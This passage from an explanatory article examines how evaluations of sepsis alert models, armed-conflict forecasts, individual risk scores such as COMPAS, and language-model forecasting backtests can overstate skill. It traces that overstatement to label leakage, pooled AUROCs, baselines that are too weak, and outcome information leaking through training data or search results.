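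In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by running version 2 without showing its scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts's Mass General Brigham system, the model reached an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. They then repeated Kamran's check and found no drop when they kept only scores from before the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

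This result is weaker than it looks because Dutta and colleagues dated sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition from the earliest culture or antibiotic, so their main analysis already ended at about the point where the check was meant to end it. They did find a small drop under the US hospital quality definition, which dates sepsis from vital signs and organ dysfunction.

Keeping only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC much further, to 0.75. That fall is hard to attribute to clinicians' suspicions, because a summary of the alerts' precision also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38. The most likely explanation is that the restriction left a smaller group of patients in which sepsis was more common. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless report no significant degradation under any definition.

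The AUROC of 0.89 also depends on which patients the score had to rank. In 68% of visits, people went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% met the criteria and the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the pooled figure therefore comes from distinguishing people who will soon go home from people sick enough to stay, just as the pooled war forecast mostly distinguished current wars from lasting peace. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody knows for certain who will be admitted when a patient arrives, although an emergency doctor can often tell.

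In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston. They first compared septic patients' highest scores in the eight hours before onset with other patients' highest scores over the whole visit, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then made a stricter comparison. For each hour, they measured how well the scores identified which patients would become septic in the next eight hours, among those who had been in the hospital equally long. The average AUROC was 0.62.

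The highest-score method overstated the model's performance in this study but probably understated it in Michigan, because the non-septic patients stayed for different lengths of time. Half of those in Tuttle's data left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to reach a high score, while Kamran's were inpatients who stayed for days. A reader therefore has to know how long the non-septic patients stayed to tell which way to adjust a published figure.

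Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Dutta and colleagues did the same and got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Both results are better than Tuttle's 0.62. Local retraining may explain part of the gap, and pooling all hours of the stay may explain another part. Sepsis mostly appears early, with 72% of Tuttle's cases in the first 12 hours, so a model can improve its result by giving new arrivals higher scores than patients who have been in a ward for a week.

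Tuttle and colleagues counted alerts hour by hour and found 24 false ones for every true one. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to keep the number manageable. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been useful.

None of these evaluations both compares patients at the same hour of their stay and stops at the first sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. So far, the evidence suggests that version 2 gives some warning but raises many false alarms, and that the AUROCs near 0.9 overstate how well it picks out the next septic patient on a ward.

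### Labels that contain their own answer

Dutta's check ran into difficulty because the definition of sepsis included doctors' orders. Measurements can cause the same problem. If a model receives the blood results that researchers use to compute the label, it can learn the formula instead of the disease.

*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) demonstrated this with data from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim. The liver component of SOFA, the organ failure score, depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A statistical model that included bilirubin explained 100% of the variation in the liver score, and its fitted curve had steps at the score's official thresholds. Without bilirubin, the other blood results explained 26% of the variation, but the model did not use them when bilirubin was available.

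A neural network given all 43 measurements behaved the same way. It predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy. When Hagmann and colleagues replaced every bilirubin value with the average, it predicted a healthy liver in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76%, roughly what it would get by always predicting a healthy liver. It had not learned to predict the score from the other measurements. In a hospital that measures bilirubin only when a doctor is worried about a patient, the model would be least useful for the other patients.

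The record of suspected infection explained 98% of the variation in the Sepsis-3 label. Without it, the other measurements together explained 6%. Nearly everyone in intensive care has some organ failure, so predicting sepsis there amounts to predicting whether a doctor suspects an infection. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had an organ failure score too low to count as sepsis.

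These experiments used measurements and labels from the same moment, so they concern diagnosis. Hagmann and colleagues argue that forecasts have the same weakness, because a patient's measurements change slowly and researchers often fill gaps by carrying the last value forward. They did not test this. The argument is strong for a pooled score, where a patient who meets the definition now will usually still meet it in six hours. It is weaker for at-risk cases, since none of them meets the definition at prediction time and reconstructing it cannot tell them apart. A model could still learn which of these patients are closest to a threshold. That would be real warning, though a doctor could see the same thing in the blood results.

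Hagmann and colleagues propose either excluding the measurements that define the label from the inputs, or forecasting those measurements and then applying the definition to the forecast. The second approach makes clear what the model has to predict. In a review they cite, 21 of 22 studies of sepsis prediction took their labels from rules such as Sepsis-3, so the problem could affect much of the field.

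Even a model that predicts sepsis before its formal onset may do so too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Version 2's advance alerts for septic patients typically came 2 hours before onset in Tuttle's hospitals and 3.4 hours before in Dutta's. Most of these alerts would have come after the surveyed clinicians wanted treatment to begin.

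Clinicians answering a survey about sepsis are already thinking about sepsis and have no other patients to see. On Michigan's wards, where Kamran used other definitions, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the formal criteria. If attentive doctors could act hours sooner than busy ones do, an alert could still help by drawing busy doctors' attention to the right patient. But developers would have to train it to predict when a patient needs treatment, and the time when the patient meets the formal criteria is a poor substitute for that.

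### Leaks that testing on old records misses

Researchers have known about the danger of hindsight in hospital data for years. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths from all the data up to the moment of death, which would score well on nearly any measure but be clinically useless. Ramadan and colleagues show how a milder form of the same error gets into published work. Their models predicted death in hospital with AUROCs near 0.98 using only diagnostic codes.

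Some codes reveal the outcome less obviously than the code for brain death does. In one of Ramadan and colleagues' models, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was among the 20 most important inputs. They suggest that staff record such minor complaints when a patient has nothing worse, so the code indicates that the patient is doing well. Removing only the alarming codes would leave this one in.

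Removing every code would also discard legitimate information, since doctors know about a patient's diabetes or broken leg from the first day. The Boston database gives only the final list of codes and doesn't record when staff entered or changed them, so researchers cannot separate the early ones from the late ones. Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 published studies used the codes anyway. They had searched for studies in order of citations per year, so this count describes the field's most cited papers, not a random sample.

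A team at Duke University found a subtler leak in its own work. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network for predicting sepsis in children within six hours. The team trained it on 17,491 hospital visits and obtained an AUROC of 0.936. It scored 0.937 on 6,545 visits from the following 18 months, so it passed a test on later patients, the safeguard that reviewers usually ask for.

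The team then connected the model to the hospital's live records for two months, without showing its alarms to bedside staff. They expected 2 alarms a day and got about 30. The model raised an alarm for almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The cause was the length of the records. For training and testing, Tang and colleagues had cut septic children's records off at onset, which reduced their average length from 460 hours to 40. Non-septic children's records averaged 77 hours. The network needed inputs of equal length, so the team padded each record with zeros to 168 hours, and a later processing step let the number of zeros affect the output. The network had learned to associate short records with sepsis, but in live use every new patient has a short record.

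After the team removed that processing step and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.782. Its summary precision score fell from 0.44 to 0.01, leaving it with almost no practical value. Testing on later patients had missed the fault because the team had prepared those records the same way, with the septic ones already cut. Only a system that received data hour by hour, before anyone knew who would become septic, could reveal it.

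Exposing the first Epic score's dependence on clinicians' orders required a cutoff like Kamran's. A silent trial would not have exposed it, because those orders are also in the live record.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

A mediocre score that reaches the right person may help patients more than an accurate one that arrives after doctors have already acted. Only trials can show whether a score helps, and they are scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured any effect on patients' care or outcomes.

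The evidence for Epic's first version is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients got antibiotics no sooner with the score than without it. Dutta and colleagues describe another in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the score. But that hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are alert to sepsis may diagnose more of the mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no lives were saved.

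Other alerts have had some success in randomized trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction, since the trial tested the two together.

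The same review reports that a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. These results would make sense if most patients were already getting prompt treatment and the alert mainly helped those whom staff might have overlooked.

Other results are less encouraging. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarizes a randomized trial of a septic shock alert, in which 39.0% of patients received the intended early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. The often-cited results for TREWS, a warning system that monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals, are favorable. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3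 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. These results are harder to interpret because clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, so the patients whose alerts went unanswered may have differed in other ways.

The largest of these randomized trials used no machine learning. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers in Saudi Arabia switched on an electronic alert at randomly chosen times in 45 hospital wards, covering 60,000 adults. The alert notified a patient's nurse and doctor when the patient met at least two of the three criteria on a bedside checklist: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in the hospital within 90 days when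 the alert was on. The checklist only registers signs that are already present and does not forecast, so an alert can save lives by getting staff to act on a condition they could have seen for themselves.

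## Armed conflict forecasts and risk scores for individuals

In the invented war example, a list of recently ended wars was enough for an AUROC of 0.75 among the peaceful regions. Recent conflict predicts where fighting will start next even better among real countries.

### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, studied monthly deaths in armed conflict in about 190 countries. They counted any month with at least one such death as a conflict month. They left out months in which a conflict was continuing, so they scored only cases in which one could begin. A conflict began in 3.8% of these cases. Right after a conflict ends, the monthly risk of a new onset is close to 40%. After more than two years of peace it is about 0.5%, and after more than ten years it is about 0.2%. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous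 conflict.

The low threshold probably explains some of this. If a rebellion kills people in March and May but nobody in April, May counts as a new onset, even though most people living there would say the war had continued. Mueller and Rauh report that their model performs similarly on larger outbreaks, with at least 50 deaths in a month.

The "hard problem" is predicting the onset of armed conflict in a country that has had no battle death for at least ten years. A forecast would be most useful there, since policymakers already know that a country just out of a war is at risk. Preventing a first conflict may also spare a country the cycle of relapses that tends to follow.

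Mueller and Rauh compared two kinds of evidence, conflict history and news text. Conflict history consisted of three counts: the months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. The news text came from more than 4 million articles, which a statistical model sorted into 30 topics, such as terror, trade and religion. The forecasts used each topic's share of the coverage of each country. For every month from February 2005 to August 2020, Mueller and Rauh trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the data available up to then and used it to forecast the following month. The figures are AUROCs.

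| Inputs | All onsets | Countries with no battle death for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all conflict onsets, adding the text of 4 million articles to three numbers about past violence does not improve the forecasts. In the hard cases, the history of violence predicts no better than guessing, and all of the combined model's skill comes from the text. The text becomes the better predictor once a country has been at peace for about 30 months.

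The pooled score can improve while the forecasts that matter most get worse. When Mueller and Rauh forecast a year ahead instead of a month, the combined model's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.96 over all onsets but fell from 0.79 to 0.73 in the hard cases.

The 0.79 is good evidence of some foresight even where there has been no recent conflict. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.71 to 0.86, because hard onsets are few, but it is well above 0.5. It is less clear whether the model predicts when conflict will start or only where. Some of the topics are regional, such as China, South America and the Middle East, so a model could use the text to work out roughly where a country is and rank countries by their permanent level of risk, without any information about timing. Mueller and Rauh found that many of the differences in coverage before an onset remain when they compare each country only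 with itself, so timing probably plays some part.

Journalists, like doctors writing hospital records, may also have been describing a crisis that had already begun. Coverage of terror is almost twice as common before a hard onset as in other months. The model's forecast would still warn of the first death, but an attentive newspaper reader might see the same danger. In Lesotho, the estimated risk rose during a political crisis in 2014 that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt. No deaths were recorded, so the alarm counts as false. The model did not predict the violence in Belarus in August 2020, but its risk estimates for Tunisia and Cameroon exceeded Mueller and Rauh's threshold for action long before the first deaths.

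Even a good ranking produces many false alarms when the event is this rare. In 10,000 country-months of long peace, there would be about 20 onsets. An AUROC of 0.79 would allow roughly half of them to be detected if a tenth of the other months were wrongly flagged. That would mean about 10 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of acting. Mueller and Rauh assume that a conflict costs $100 billion, that a month of prevention costs $1 billion, and that prevention works one time in four. On average, prevention then saves more than it costs if the risk of an onset exceeds 4%, because 0.04 × 0.25 × $100 billion = $1 billion. That is 20 times the average risk in the hard cases, so a government would act only on the highest forecasts. Mueller and Rauh calculate that following their model would still have meant hundreds of interventions in countries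 without a recent conflict. If prevention worked only one time in twenty, the risk would have to exceed 20% to justify acting.

### Where violence happens and when

Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, tested local forecasts in Colombia and Indonesia, which have unusually detailed records. They gave several algorithms hundreds of facts about each locality, including past violence, terrain, ethnic makeup, weather and crop prices, and averaged their forecasts for the following year. They tried to predict hot spots (places with at least five violent incidents in a year) and escalations (rises of at least one standard deviation from the year before). An escalation was about five extra incidents in Indonesia and three or four in Colombia. The AUROCs below come from a 2019 version of the study.

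| Forecast | All predictors | Only traits that do not change | Only last year's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spots, Indonesia | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Hot spots, Colombia | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Escalations, Indonesia | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Escalations, Colombia | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

Bazzi and colleagues conclude that their models find hot spots reliably but predict new outbreaks and escalations poorly, despite an AUROC of 0.84. Mountains and distance from the nearest city do not change from one year to the next, so they can't show in which year violence will rise. They can only show which places are prone to sudden rises, but the second column shows that this is enough to get almost the whole score. The models did especially badly at predicting whether a place would be more violent than its own average.

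A persistence baseline would not have exposed this. Last year's outcome on its own is nearly useless for predicting escalations, so a developer who used it as the baseline could claim a large gain, from 0.53 to 0.84. The appropriate baseline is how often escalations usually occur in each place. Hamill and Juras's example of two islands shows the same problem, because a forecaster appeared skillful just by knowing which island was warmer.

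Bazzi and colleagues also trained the models on data from all years for half of the localities and predicted violence in the other half. The models did about as well as when forecasting a year ahead, which again suggests that they had mostly learned what violent places look like.

Changing conditions such as natural disasters, rainfall and commodity prices added little to the forecasts, although other studies have found that some of them cause violence. One possible reason is that the training years contained too few such shocks for the models to learn from. Another is that governments send soldiers where they expect trouble, and if the soldiers prevent violence, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

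These results are compatible with the 0.79 that Mueller and Rauh obtained from news text. News changes monthly and can reflect rising tension, whereas Bazzi and colleagues used annual data, much of it on slow-moving conditions. They suggest that media and mobile phone data could improve forecasts of timing.

### Competitions to predict change

In 2020, VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project with researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, ran a competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths from conflict. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022) explain in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* that existing systems had become good at predicting whether a place would have conflict, largely because conflict recurs, but repeatedly failed to predict when violence would surge or die down. Fifteen teams made forecasts for Africa two to seven months ahead, both by country and in squares about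 55 km wide. They made one set of forecasts for 2017–2019 and another for October 2020 to March 2021, which was still in the future when they submitted their entries.

The organizers defined the change over $s$ months as

$$\ln(Y_t + 1) - \ln(Y_{t-s} + 1)$$

where $Y_t$ is the number of deaths in month $t$. The logarithm makes a rise from 1,000 deaths to 2,700 count about the same as a rise from 100 to 270. Under this definition the persistence baseline forecasts zero everywhere, so nobody earns credit for knowing that a war is under way.

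Forecasting the change in deaths instead of their future level leaves the errors the same. Today's deaths are known, so a forecast that misses the change by some amount misses the future level by the same amount on the same logarithmic scale. The competition changed the comparison, because a forecast of no change became the natural baseline.

The forecast target also combines the onset of violence with changes in existing wars. A first death in a peaceful country counts as a change of 0.69, and a rise from 100 deaths to 270 in an existing war counts as 0.99. A team could therefore improve its score by better predicting the course of current wars, without foreseeing any new ones.

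The organizers' accounts of the results differ. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote that the models had predicted changes better than a baseline, and that a combination of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most of the entries had done worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. The two statements may refer to different baselines, and the results depend heavily on the choice of measure.

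Suppose a peaceful country has a 10% chance of a conflict with 100 deaths next month, and a model correctly estimates this. On the competition's scale, the conflict would be a change of 4.6, so the average expected change is 0.46. Forecasting 0.46 rather than zero lowers the expected squared error by 10%, but it raises the expected absolute error by 80%, because nine times out of ten no conflict occurs. One of the competition's measures combined absolute error with a penalty for getting the direction wrong. The scoring committee noted that, with the settings chosen, no model could beat a forecast of no change on this measure, and relied mainly on squared error. A model may lose to "no change" on such a measure only because it correctly forecast a small risk, so the loss is weak evidence that it lacks foresight.

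For the 2023/24 round, VIEWS asked for probabilities instead of single numbers. Before a war breaks out, the best single guess is usually zero deaths, which hides the risk that users care about. A 1% chance of 120 deaths has the same average as an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two, but a government would want to know which one it faced. Thirteen teams forecast the number of deaths, rather than the change in that number, for July 2024 to June 2025 and for each year from 2018 to 2023. The main measure of accuracy extends the Brier score to a full range of possible outcomes.

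The organizers also scored some simple benchmarks, which Hegre and colleagues describe in a 2024 preprint. In country-level forecasts for 2018–2023, predicting zero deaths everywhere had an average error of 57. Repeating the death count from the last known month had an average error of 158, mostly because its error in 2023 was 679. For every month of 2023, it used the count from October 2022, which was probably among the bloodiest months of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, a war that a ceasefire halted the next month. A benchmark called Conflictology, which treats a country's past 12 monthly death counts as equally likely outcomes, had an average error of 49. That is 69% lower than the error from repeating the last known month, but only 13% lower than the error from predicting zero everywhere.

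PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, reported that as of February 2025, Conflictology led both the country and smaller-area rankings for the period after July 2024. The tree-based models described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which forecast the smaller areas, were among the closest entries. If a country had no deaths in the past year, Conflictology puts the chance of any deaths at zero, so it can never predict a war after a year of peace. Its lead despite this limitation shows that the average score depended little on predicting new wars.

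Average errors can hide the same problem in later tests. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) compares a new model with the VIEWS forecasts for August 2024 to July 2025. The places with the most deaths in that period were Ukraine (57,166), Israel and Palestine (17,427), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (14,537), and Sudan (10,506). All four wars were under way before the test began, so an error measured in deaths would mostly reflect how well a model tracked known wars. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) also uses VIEWS as its benchmark, in four six-month periods of 2022 and 2023. To show that a model foresees new wars, its developers would have to score it separately on places at peace, even if it beat VIEWS overall.

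### Predicting people's futures from their pasts

Scores for individuals raise a similar question about fixed differences. A bank's score might predict that someone will default based on how they handle money, or based on how often people from their neighborhood default. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, call the second kind of prediction *backward prediction*. They distinguish the data a model receives about a person, $X$, from the person's background, $W$, such as place of birth or parents' education. The model uses $X$ to make a prediction, $h(X)$, of an outcome, $Y$.

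A model is a pure backward predictor if its predictions carry no information about who will have the outcome among people with the same background. It is a pure forward predictor if its predictions are unrelated to background. Most models are neither. Removing background from the inputs doesn't prevent backward prediction, because a model can often infer background from the rest of a person's record.

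Hardt and Kim propose two tests. The *backward prediction baseline* is the lowest error possible when predicting the outcome from background alone. If a model's error is barely lower, stereotyping would be nearly as accurate. The *backward rounding baseline* is the lowest error possible when predicting the model's own output from background. If that error is small, the model can add little to what background already provides.

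In an invented example, half of a bank's customers come from a town where 70% default and half from a town where 30% do. A score that gives everyone their town's default rate has a Brier score of 0.21, the same as the backward prediction baseline. A better score also distinguishes people within each town. It correctly gives half the customers in the first town a 90% probability of default and the other half 50%, and it correctly gives half of those in the second town 50% and the other half 10%. Its Brier score is 0.17, an improvement of 0.04.

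An auditor could find that 0.04 without knowing who defaulted. The better score always differs from its town's average by 0.2, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. Hardt and Kim prove that this holds in general for squared error, provided the model meets a condition they call weak calibration:

$$E\big[(h(X) - g(W))^2\big] = E\big[(Y - g(W))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - h(X))^2\big]$$

Here $E$ means the average over everyone, and $g(W)$ is the model's average prediction for people with background $W$. The left side contains no outcomes, so an auditor can compute it from the predictions and backgrounds alone. This is useful when outcomes take years to arrive, or when the score changes them, as when the bank refuses loans to people with bad scores.

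The weak calibration condition matters because it rules out variation that is only noise. Suppose a developer added random noise to the score that gives everyone their town's rate. The predictions would then vary within each town, and the left side would wrongly suggest that the score contained information about individuals. But checking weak calibration requires outcomes. Without them, an auditor can still conclude that a score can't distinguish people with the same background if they all get nearly the same score, whether or not it is calibrated. If their scores vary, the auditor can't tell whether the variation is informative.

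Hardt and Kim applied their tests to a US survey of medical spending with 28,512 participants. The task was to predict who would have a combined total of more than three medical visits, nights in the hospital and days of home care in 2019. This was true of 53.17% of participants, so always guessing "yes" gives an error of 46.83%. The full models could use people's answers about their health, work and insurance from the first interview of the year, along with 17 demographic variables, such as age, sex, race, education and language. With all three algorithms that Hardt and Kim tried, models that used only the demographic variables performed nearly as well as the full models.

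They argue that there is little point in using such scores to choose individuals for help, because choosing by background would work about as well. If a score were a pure backward predictor, picking people by score within a group would be no better than picking them at random. They do not think backward prediction is always wrong, but they think it should direct attention to the conditions people live in.

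The result is easy to overinterpret because the 17 variables include age. A person's date of birth is in the past, but an 80-year-old needs more care than a 20-year-old mainly because of their current health. Hardt and Kim acknowledge that choosing what counts as background is not a purely technical decision. The outcome also covered all of 2019, including the weeks before the first interview, so some of the visits the models had to predict had probably already happened.

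### Testing against the present instead

These tests mostly use past circumstances as background variables. To detect recognition, an evaluator can replace them with the current state, such as whether a country is at war or a patient is already on antibiotics, and keep the same formulas. The backward prediction baseline then becomes the best forecast that uses only the current state, which is a persistence baseline that allows for the chance of change. The rounding baseline then measures how much a system's forecasts vary among cases in the same state. In the invented war example, the forecaster gave every region at war 90% and every peaceful region 1%, so the rounding baseline would be zero. An evaluator could calculate this before the month was over.

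A model can pass one test and fail the other. Hardt and Kim also used a US income survey of 39,720 people to predict whether a household's income would be more than three times the poverty line in the survey's next wave. The models' inputs included the household's income in the current wave, and the background variables were demographic, such as race, education and age. A model that assumed incomes would stay the same could beat the demographic baseline and so appear to predict the future, but it would show no skill against a baseline of current income. Conversely, if a model could predict which comfortable households would become poor using only where the parents grew up, it would fail the test against background but still give a warning.

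The current-state test has to be read differently for armed conflict in two ways. First, a pure forward predictor would be a poor forecaster, because it would have to ignore whether a war is under way. Evaluators should look for forecasts that use the present state and also add information to it. Second, when events are rare, a small rounding baseline doesn't mean that a system is useless. Suppose a forecaster flagged a tenth of long-peaceful country-months, this tenth contained half of the onsets, and the forecaster gave each group its correct risk. That would be valuable, but it would remove only about 0.4% of the squared error, because the risk would still be just 1% in the flagged months and 0.1% in the others. An AUROC on at-risk cases would show the improvement much more clearly.

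The result also depends on how finely the evaluator describes the current state. For a sepsis score, the description would have to include doctors' orders as well as the formal criteria.

### Scores for defendants and students

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Hardt and Kim had no access to the model or its training data, so they used scores that the news organization ProPublica published in 2016, together with records of who reoffended within two years. They found that the number of prior convictions alone appeared to account for all of the score's predictive power.

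Prior convictions differ from background facts such as place of birth because they reflect what the defendant did, or at least what the courts decided the defendant did. They are already on the defendant's record when the prediction is made, so this audit comes close to a test against the current state. It doesn't show that COMPAS merely recognizes something that has already happened, because any new crime would come after the prediction. As with the list of recently ended wars, the warning is real, but the vendor has to show that the score predicts better than a count of prior convictions, which any judge can make.

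Even if COMPAS scores and the number of prior convictions predict reoffending equally accurately, the scores may still add information. The two predictors can be right about different people, and a judge would then do better with both. A more direct test would compare defendants with the same number of convictions and check whether those with higher scores reoffend more often. ProPublica's data also have well-documented flaws, so the result is more useful as an example of comparing a score with a simple baseline than as a final judgment of COMPAS.

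The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction runs an early warning system that scores students on their risk of dropping out. Hardt and Kim summarize a 2023 study of it by Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, which found that the predictions were accurate but relied mainly on students' surroundings, such as the share of pupils at their school who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. To that extent, two students at the same school get similar scores even if only one is struggling. The scores would then be a reasonable guide to which schools need more money or staff, but a poor guide to which student a counselor should see first.

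Lunch eligibility describes a school's present circumstances, but it doesn't show whether a particular student has begun to drop out. The school already knows which students have stopped coming to class. To find out whether the score gives counselors any warning, an evaluator would have to compare students at the same school who still attend regularly and check whether those with high scores are more likely to drop out.

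## AI forecasting benchmarks that ask about events already past

A conflict forecasting system can score well by detecting a war that is already under way. Language models can score well even more easily, because researchers often test them on events that are over, and a model can find the outcome or recall it from its training data.

Researchers save time by backtesting, which means testing models on events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test as asking about events that have not happened yet, waiting, and scoring the answers, which can take months or years. A backtest gives a score at once and lets developers compare each new model on the same questions. But the outcome can leak to the model through its training, its searches or the question itself.

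### What the model remembers

A language model learns from text written up to some date, its training cutoff, and it may have read about any event before then, even if it never saw the test question. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training data often include both a news story and later articles on how the market reacted. A model can therefore learn that a company announced a loan and that its shares then jumped.

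The usual precaution is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and some of the dates don't account for later rounds of training. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in 2023, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that this could have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit that October.

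A model's release date is a safer limit, but it leaves few questions for testing a new model. Some researchers have instead told models to ignore what they learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions. A 52% performance gap remained between models told to ignore the outcomes and models that did not know them. Prior knowledge influenced the forecasts even when the models' written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, so reading the reasoning is not a reliable check.

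Removing a company's name from a text doesn't reliably stop a language model from identifying the company. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) removed company names from excerpts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4 still identified the company 70% of the time, and 61% when they also removed product names.

A more thorough solution is to train models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models, each trained on text up to a given year. When a model rated headlines from the year after its training ended, a trading strategy based on the ratings had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 3.20. When the latest model rated headlines from all years, the ratio was 3.65. Foreknowledge probably explains much of the difference, but most of the performance did not depend on it. This approach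 can't show how well a current leading model forecasts, because a model trained only on old text would be a different and more outdated one.

### What the search engine returns

Most forecasting systems also search the web, and testers set the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked whether these filters work. They retrieved about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about the answer. It gave the same grade as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one grade.

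| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page of major leakage | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page stating the answer | 41% | 55% |

Many websites update a page without changing its date. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023, and a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. A timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war implies that there was none by 2024.

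El Lahib and colleagues then had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.108 when it read only the pages with major leakage, 0.242 when it read only clean pages, and 0.244 with no search at all. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so nearly all the apparent skill came from the leaks.

The gain of 0.13 was measured on 93 questions that each had a page stating the answer, so it is not an average for a whole benchmark. If the gain were the same for 41% of questions and zero for the rest, the average would be about 0.055. That would still be larger than the gap between the general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), which was 0.034 on one widely used set of questions, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). In a real backtest, the leaky pages would also be mixed with many clean ones,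 which might weaken their effect.

Leakage was more common for older questions. About 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% on Google for 2025. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found in *ForecastGym* that backtests on very recent events are not safe from leakage either. They saved the results of four commercial search services in September 2026, while the questions were still open, and repeated some of the searches once the outcomes were known, at most two months later.

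Three of the services could exclude later pages. Even with that filter on, the results practically stated the outcome for 43% of 60 questions on one service, 60% on another and 92% on Exa. The grading model also flagged 10% of questions when it checked results saved before the outcome, but most of those flags were false alarms or reflected facts that were already public. Exa's filter only lowered the share of results that leaked later information from 31% to 27%, because it let through all undated pages, which made up 61% of the results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with Exa's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with results saved before the outcome.

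A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old, because search engines rank pages using current information about what turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, one of the top results was an article on how the Electoral College works. The date became strongly associated with US politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's virology institute.

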